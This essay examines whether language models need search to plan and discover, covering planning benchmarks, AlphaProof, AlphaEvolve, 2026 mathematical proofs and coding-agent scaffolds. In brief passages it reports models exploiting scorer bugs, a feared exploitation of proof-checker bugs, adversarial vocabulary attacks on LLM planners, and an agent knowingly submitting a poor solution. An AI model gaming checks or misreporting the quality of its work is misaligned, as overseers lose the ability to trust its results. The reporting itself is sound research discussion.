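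Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests for the models' failures. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks needs some 330,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials. Apple's River Crossing puzzle had a worse flaw. In it, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple counted the models' answers as failures.

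Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they replied that the token limit could not explain the collapse with eight disks, where the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Lawsen had already conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models stop early to avoid a long answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested that suggestion by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest versions were small puzzles with a boat for three, which have few valid solutions.

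A better explanation for the Hanoi results is that small mistakes add up. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it will finish the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts and the eight-disk puzzle in only 8%. With 99.9% accuracy per move, the figures are 97% and 77%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on a version with shuffled disk labels falls as it would if small random errors accumulated. A fixed error rate does not fully explain the results, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

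Apple's own results also suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the solution, not finding it, because giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not raise their scores. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so the puzzle is a poor test of whether a model needs search. It is relevant to the forecast because it shows that a long plan can fail when the model loses track of the state. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its programmers had supplied exact rules for updating the board.

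### Reasoning models against classical planners

Classical planners were still well ahead of language models in the first half of 2025. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine language models 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4% of the problems, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

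Newer models have closed most of that gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; extended 2026) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 actions. For each task, the models received a formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked their plans. For comparison, three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task.

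Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. The totals hide large differences between domains, each of which had 45 tasks:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
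|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 31 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
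| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 253 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The planners still solved more tasks than the language models in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and, narrowly, Transport. In Rovers, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as any language model. Using the best planner for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that choice relies on already knowing the results.

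The language models did especially well in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers, a method that always works and needs almost no search. A model that can apply a reliable procedure like this can write a very long plan without comparing many alternatives. One of GPT-5's valid plans for Miconic had 1,729 actions. The planners did better in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but never pull them, so a bad early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. One exception to this pattern is Floortile, where Gemini 3.1 Pro led even though the domain restricts how the painting robots can move.

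Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings. GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. To do this, it wrote much longer chains of thought, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains, Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, from their structure, so it may have used procedures it already knew for them. It never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further in the unrecognised domains, but the loss there was slightly smaller, at 7 tasks out of 141 compared with 7 out of 104 in the recognised ones.

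These results contradict the claim that a language model needs a separate planner to find long plans. It may still need extended reasoning, since GPT-4.1, which answers without it, solved only 20 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of the improvement, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways too. Goebel and Zips made a closer comparison by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking raised its success rate only from 58.1% to 63.4%, although their prompt made every model write out some reasoning.

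Kambhampati's 2024 position is ambiguous in the same way as Hassabis's. If a reasoning model still counts as a language model working by itself, Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is now wrong. His group avoided this conclusion in its o1 study by treating reasoning models as a new kind of system.

### Cost and the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues ran each classical planner on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. When a planner solved a task, it usually did so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time, even where they solved more tasks. A classical planner is still the obvious first choice for a company that already has a formal description of its problem. Language models are more attractive when nobody has written such a description.

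A validator can make up for a model's unreliability by rejecting invalid plans, but it can't determine whether a shorter plan exists. Some classical planners guarantee a shortest plan if they finish. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that offers this guarantee when a language model writes the plan by itself.

A model may still find shortest plans in practice. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig out particular blocks from many towers and build a new tower with them (*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, 2026). It found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 target blocks, while LAMA, a classical planner, had difficulty at about 25. Another classical planner, which guarantees shortest plans, solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

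In most of these problems, every target block was in a different tower. The solver can then remove whatever covers each target and stack the targets in order, and the length of the shortest plan is

2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

With three targets under 3, 5 and 2 other blocks, this gives 2 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 24 actions. A short program could therefore write a shortest plan without searching. When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, so that the order of work mattered more, Gemini still found a valid plan for about 58% of problems. But it found a shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the best procedure for the simple case and used a less efficient one when that procedure did not apply. The results suggest that Gemini mostly did not search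 for the shortest plan, since such a search would have compared different orders of work.

### Harder disguises and outside planners

Later studies suggest that the small effect of disguise on Gemini 3.1 Pro may not generalize. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues reported that a language model's success on Blocksworld fell steadily from 67.5% to 40.0% as they renamed more of the facts in the problem description. The states, legal moves and shortest plans stayed the same. The model never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained badly formed or illegal actions.

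In November, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) used one language model to invent disguises that would confuse other models. These attacks cut planning performance by over 70% in some cases, even for systems designed to be robust. The attacked models still showed some understanding of the disguised rules but could no longer plan well with them. Corrêa and colleagues had used meaningless random strings, whereas an attacker can look for names that mislead. The two results are compatible, but the second shows that even strong reasoning models, unlike classical planners, do not work from the formal rules alone.

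An outside program can remove much of this weakness. *EvoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, adds an evolutionary search to the open model Qwen3-32B. In its tests, language models planning directly solved none of the disguised Blocksworld problems, while the combined system solved 74.0% with one disguise and 78.7% with another.

A different approach is to have the language model describe the problem and leave the planning to a classical planner. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a task in ordinary English and writes a formal version, including the conditions and effects that the English leaves out. Fast Downward then searches for a plan, which may fail if the description is wrong. The model can use the errors Fast Downward reports to revise the description. With open-weight models, this produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, whose plans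 had between 2 and 557 actions. The best direct approach reached 74.5%. Earlier methods of translating tasks for a planner, which Laule and colleagues adapted for the comparison, reached at most 45.3%.

So the claim that outside search can improve a language model's planning still holds, and so does Kambhampati's case for outside checkers wherever a wrong plan would have serious consequences. These combined systems used weaker models than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini has less room to improve, but the results by domain suggest that outside search would help it too. If each of the eight domains had been given to whichever did best there, Gemini or one of the three classical planners, they would have solved 282 of the 360 tasks, 37 more than Gemini solved alone.

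## Results beyond the training data: proofs, programs and conjectures

Legg predicted that no system would go truly beyond its training data without powerful search. Testing this requires a result that is both new and verifiable. Solving a planning task with hundreds of blocks takes skill, but nobody learns anything new from the answer. Language models had produced many new, verifiable results by the end of 2026, so the argument is now about how much search they needed.

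### AlphaProof's tree of proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A Lean proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. Each command, called a tactic, either settles a goal or replaces it with others, and Lean rejects any tactic that is not logically valid. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

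Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues described the system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025. A transformer with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, much as AlphaZero's network proposes moves and evaluates positions. A tree search uses both outputs to decide which partial proof to extend.

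The tree differs from a game tree because some tactics split a goal. A proof by induction leaves two goals, the starting case and the step from each number to the next, and the program has to prove both. AlphaProof scores such a position by its harder goal. If one goal seems to need two more tactics and the other seven, the position counts as seven tactics from a finished proof.

Too few problems existed in Lean to train the network, so the researchers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. It learned from Lean's check of each proof, as AlphaZero had learned from wins and losses determined by the rules of chess.

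For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on the problem it is trying to solve. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof learns from these while it keeps trying the original. Like a reasoning model, AlphaProof learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, but it can solve some of the easier variants first and learn from those. On past Olympiad problems, extending the search from two minutes of chip time to twelve hours raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points. Training on variants added roughly another 15 points, though it used far more computation.

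DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024, after people had translated the six problems into Lean. It solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including one that only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. It uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program to work out what follows. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

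AlphaProof shows that AlphaZero's method works outside games, as Hassabis and Legg had expected. It is weaker evidence that the method can make new discoveries, because the people who set Olympiad problems already know the solutions.

### Programs that write better programs

By December 2023, two months after his interview, DeepMind had made a discovery of the kind Legg described. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported it in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*. Their system, FunSearch, keeps a collection of short programs. It prompts a language model with a few of the better ones to get an improved version, then runs and scores the result. It adds programs that score well to the collection for use in later prompts.

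One problem FunSearch worked on was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each of eight axes, with no three points on a line, counting lines that wrap round the edges. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. Its language model was an ordinary code-writing model with no training in extended reasoning, and FunSearch called it around a million times. The result fits Legg's prediction very well, because a model that imitated human code went beyond its data once an outside search selected among its suggestions.

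AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues presented in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models. It can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of about 10 to 20 lines. It also needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, which fits Hassabis's remark that a better model allows a smaller search.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks and using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. DeepMind's AlphaTensor had earlier reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1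 + 1 = 0. A method from 1970 takes 46, but it relies on being able to swap the order of the entries being multiplied, so it can't be applied to blocks to multiply larger matrices.

An optimization program searched numerically and found a way to multiply the matrices in 48 multiplications. The language model repeatedly rewrote that program, and the evaluator scored each version by the fewest multiplications it achieved.

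Novikov and colleagues also measured what the outer search contributed. They kept the same language models but gave them the original program every time, so no attempt could build on an earlier one. Results on matrix multiplication were clearly worse. This is one of the closest published comparisons to a direct test of Legg's claim, and it supports the claim, at least for the models of early 2025.

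### Gold medals in ordinary language

At the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

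These models did better than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had a year earlier, took hours instead of days, and didn't need a person to translate the problems. Google attributed its result partly to parallel lines of thought, and had also given the model general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Neither company disclosed how many lines of reasoning its system followed or how it picked the proof to submit, so it is unclear from the scores whether a single chain of thought would have been enough.

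In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems, using an outside program that had the model look for errors in its own proofs, correct them and start again if necessary. The model solved five of the six problems. Without the program, it had earned 31.6% of the marks in an independent evaluation that picked the best of 32 answers. The program used no tree search or formal checker, but it more than doubled the score of a model that already reasoned at length.

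### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

The proofs of 2026 solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The companies behind them disclosed very different amounts about their methods:

| Result | Source of the proof | What is public about attempts and search | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture disproved, May | General-purpose OpenAI reasoning model | No scaffold for searching proof strategies | Outside mathematicians |
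| Navier–Stokes problem, September | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents in the successful group, with researchers redirecting the work | Lean |
| Local smoothing conjecture proved, October | OpenAI models | Method undisclosed | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis proved, November | Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic | Some account of who supplied which ideas; computation undisclosed | Lean, with several independent checkers |
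| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved, December | Unreleased OpenAI model | Method undisclosed | Lean, for the central theorem |

Of these results, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the most awkward for the forecast. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. A new OpenAI reasoning model produced the disproof while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI stressed that the model was not specialized in mathematics or "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". That description rules out a system like AlphaProof, but the model may still have made repeated attempts, and testing it on a whole collection of problems gave it many chances to solve one.

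OpenAI followed this in the summer with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI gave much more detail about its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it.

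The effort began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each. They divided agents running on an unreleased model into groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The researchers asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample.

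In the first success, on a smaller question, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that breakdown can occur in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on to the others. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," OpenAI's Dan Roberts said in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The researchers also switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

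About 10,000 agents running at once reached the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 15 million times as many as DeepSeek-R1 used on an average competition problem. They produced 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, valued that total at $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million at the same price.

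This was a search in the ordinary sense, since it had branches, divided effort among them, and shifted effort towards the most promising. But people used judgment for much of what a tree search calculates by formula. They decided from the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was worth more effort, whereas AlphaZero would have compared average values and visit counts. OpenAI mentions no value function or tree of proof steps.

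A dispute over credit complicates the claim that the system went beyond its training data. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents solved the version without one. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen this work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly, so copying is a poor explanation for the result. Leaked ideas could still have made a promising direction easier to find.

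### Local smoothing, Riemann and the four-dimensional sphere

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how strongly waves can focus. Waves may concentrate sharply at certain moments, but the conjecture implies that they are much more spread out at a typical moment. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension, and a Lean version followed a day later. 杨 (2026) explained in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. The report gives these dates but not the number of agents or attempts, or whether a search program directed the work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called the manuscripts it released that day "raw research data" and recruited outside experts to organize efforts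 to understand them.

The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a Lean proof. The hypothesis set a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a basic problem in logic, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. The disproof is a particularly good test of Legg's view that language models mostly mimic the human ingenuity in their data, because most of the experts whose work OpenAI's system could have imitated believed the hypothesis was true.

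More is known about who contributed what to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely a simple formula can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his statement about working with Claude. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then took the work far beyond what he had contributed.

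The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier analogue of the hypothesis, in which the unknowns are functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which requires derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense. The new proof replaces this with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In the one example Alpöge gave out of dozens, Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI result of 6 October, which also concerned Stepanov's method, to a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November.

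Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used, as Grey Enlightenment pointed out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). Mowshowitz's excerpts from the statement also don't include how many attempts Claude made or whether a program coordinated them. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't establish whether the model searched.

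The checking was unusually thorough because Alpöge had published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of these come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Breitner (2026) explained in *Riemann con leche* that he had built one of the two because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not seen any agent try this without being told to. The worry is reasonable, since DeepSeek's models learned to exploit their scorers' mistakes, and a long search gives a model more opportunities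 to find a bug.

In December, OpenAI's system disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the basic shape of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Six papers, totaling about 465 pages, construct "exotic" spheres that are equivalent to the ordinary one under continuous deformation but not smooth deformation. The papers came from an internal model, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026). Neither that report nor GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes any sampling, agents or search. The Lean proof covers the existence of a counterexample, but some further statements, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, appear only in the papers.

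OpenAI gave two separate arguments. One, which has no Lean version yet, uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the argument followed a programme the three had helped to create. So the conclusion was new, but important parts of the argument had already been published, as they had for Alpöge's proof.

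These proofs went beyond the training data if the test is whether a result is new and verifiable. Critics could still call them recombination, which Legg had already acknowledged the models of 2023 could do, but that standard would also rule out most human mathematics, since mathematicians build on one another's tools.

### Whether this counts as search

Those who think the forecast was wrong about search can point to two OpenAI results. OpenAI's account of the unit-distance disproof rules out the use of a planner like AlphaZero's, and its long account of Navier–Stokes does not mention one. A general model has also overtaken AlphaEvolve, a specialized search system, on matrix multiplication, one of the problems AlphaEvolve had worked on. Applied recursively, AlphaEvolve's method multiplies n×n matrices in roughly n^2.79 steps, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. The *OpenAI Math Collection*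 (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased model, lists a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Comparing it only with AlphaEvolve's result somewhat overstates the advance, because theorists had already reached about 2.37 by methods that are useless for matrices of practical size. OpenAI also warns in the catalogue that results without a Lean proof may contain mistakes.

OpenAI released 706 significant results on 6 October, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If each had cost as much as Navier–Stokes, the total at Willison's prices would have been about $4.6 billion, so most of them probably took far less searching.

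The opposing argument is that long reasoning, many attempts and checking together are a search, however the program is written. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of proving a theorem in a single attempt. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and Lean can identify the valid proof. Without the repetition and the checker, nobody would call the model capable of proving the theorem. The Navier–Stokes agents also shared what they found, which makes them more like AlphaEvolve's growing collection of programs than like independent samples. The reinforcement learning used to train such models is also a simple kind of search.

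The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what "search" means. If it means a tree of steps with a learned value function, the evidence is now against Legg's prediction, and the unit-distance result is the clearest counterexample. If it means generating many possibilities and selecting among them, at any stage from training to the final answer, every result here is consistent with the prediction. But that meaning is so broad that only a pretrained model alone could refute the prediction, by answering directly and proving something new without many tries, and no laboratory has reported such a case.

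Legg's phrase "powerful search in the process" fits the broad meaning of search better than the narrow one. On that reading, he was right about an important point, that imitating human text would not be enough, but his example of AlphaGo was a poor guide to the form the solution would take.

A laboratory could get better evidence by giving one model the same unsolved problems and the same amount of computation under three methods: a single long chain of thought, independent attempts, and an outside search. The AlphaEvolve comparison and Huang and Yang's loop come closest to this, and in both the outside program helped a great deal. But both used models much weaker than the systems of late 2026, and neither gave all three methods equal computation.

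All of these results also come from fields where someone can check whether an answer is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks these methods may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case a model could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding. Patel's question of what counts as winning when there is no game remains open for such tasks.

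### Solving a conjecture and inventing one

Hassabis had a stricter idea of originality than Legg did. He has long distinguished between extending what people know, as AlphaGo did with Move 37, and inventing something like the game of Go itself. In mathematics, this is the difference between proving a conjecture and coming up with one that mathematicians consider worth proving. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that coming up with such a conjecture is much harder.

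The major proofs of 2026 all solved problems that people had posed between 1859 and 2000, and people at the laboratories chose which ones to attempt. First Proof tested AI systems on questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. Anthropic (2026) concluded from this test in February that evaluation would have to move on to "generating questions about which problems to solve".

However, proving a hard conjecture often requires invention. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seems to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof and Claude's chain of theta lifts are inventions of this kind. People set the goal in both cases, but the model had to come up with an object that the problem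 did not mention.

An episode from August 2026 comes closer to what Hassabis had in mind. Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the process it found a different result about the Riemann zeta function, which extended earlier work by human mathematicians. Anthropic reported that Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Claude had recognised that a result it had not been asked for was worth reporting. The result was still a by-product of an assigned problem, and much more modest than a conjecture that occupies a field for decades.

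Producing conjectures is not difficult. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti was already generating them about graphs in the 1980s. Telling which ones matter is harder, and the methods of AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve do not solve this problem, because Lean can establish that a statement is true but cannot measure whether it is interesting. A search for good conjectures would need a value function for mathematical interest. Language models may have learned something like this from what mathematicians write, but the final judgment can take years because it depends on what other people manage to do with the idea.

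### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a more definite test of invention. A laboratory would train a system only on what people knew before a certain year, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Some reports give the cut-off as 1901 and others as 1911.

Only the 1901 cut-off tests whether a system can find Einstein's question for itself. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and begun to calculate how the Sun would bend light. A system with training data up to 1911 would therefore start with his question and several of his main ideas. It would still have to connect them with the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had developed in the previous century, and find the right equations. A system with data only up to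 1901 would first have to discover special relativity, and would have to see for itself that the accepted theory of gravity needed replacing.

Part of the answer could be checked at either date. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A program could therefore generate many theories and keep those that gave the right figure. If it succeeded that way, people would argue again over what counts as search.

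In December 2025, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models with suitable cut-offs, built for historical research. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained only on text written before a given year. The earliest cut-off, 1913, is late enough to include more of Einstein's preparatory work but predates the finished theory. The models were trained on 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of what DeepSeek used for the pretrained model behind R1, so if one of them failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too weak to do physics at all.

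A serious attempt would need far more old text than that, and people have digitized only a limited amount. The builders would also have to remove every later preface, footnote and misdated document, because a single mention of curved spacetime could reveal the answer. Synthetic data might make up for the shortage, but a modern model that wrote it would have been trained on text about relativity and could include the idea in what it wrote.

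## Agent scaffolds and long tasks

Hassabis wanted assistants that get things done. Unlike a model in a formal planning test, which finishes its plan before anyone checks it, such an assistant has to act, see what happens and adjust. An agent scaffold is the software that lets a language model do this by running it in a loop with tools and stored notes.

### One software task, step by step

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that sometimes deducts a discount twice. The scaffold sends the model this request with a list of tools and standing instructions. If the model outputs a command, such as a search for "discount" in the shop's files, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the token budget runs out.

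The model might proceed like this:

1. It writes a short plan: reproduce the fault, find the cause, fix it, and check that everything else still works.
2. It writes a test that fills a basket, changes one item and checks the total. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
3. It reads the code for the total and sees that every change to the basket applies the discount again.
4. It edits the code and runs all the tests. Its own test passes, but an older one for gift vouchers now fails.
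5. It revises its plan, because the vouchers relied on the faulty calculation, and corrects that code too.
6. It saves a note of its changes, in case the conversation outgrows the context window.
7. It starts another copy of the model, called a subagent, to look for the same mistake in other files and report back.

In a very long conversation, the scaffold may also replace the older messages with a summary, which developers call compaction.

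Scaffolds differ in how much they add to the basic loop of actions and results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared four. The simplest, ReAct, has only this loop. OpenAI's Codex is similar but has a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also lets the model start subagents at any time. Both commercial products come with much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long jobs.

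The fourth scaffold, Triframe, plays a larger role in choosing actions. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

### What the loop lacks

A typical coding agent has only rough equivalents of the parts of the planner that Hassabis described:

| Part of an AlphaZero-like planner | Nearest equivalent in a coding agent | Main difference |
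|---|---|---|
| Policy | The language model | It usually proposes one action instead of weighing all of them |
| World model | Running the code | The action really happens |
| Value function | Test results and the model's own opinion | Tests mostly judge finished work |
| Tree of alternatives | The conversation and saved versions of files | Nothing records which alternatives remain or how good they looked |

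Triframe comes closest to a planner, since its raters act as a crude value function. But it compares only candidates for the next action, so it amounts to best-of-N sampling at every step. In the other scaffolds, the model can compare plans only in its chain of thought.

One of METR's test runs shows what can go wrong without a search tree. Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, wrote a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway, whereas a search like AlphaZero's would have turned to an alternative. METR's tester suspected that the model had a strong drive to tick items off its list and was averse to unticking them.

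In programming, an agent can partly make up for the lack of a simulator by running the program in a separate copy of the system and undoing any change that fails, so it doesn't have to predict the outcome. A negotiator can't test an offer this way, because the other side will remember it even after it is withdrawn.

### How METR measures the length of a task

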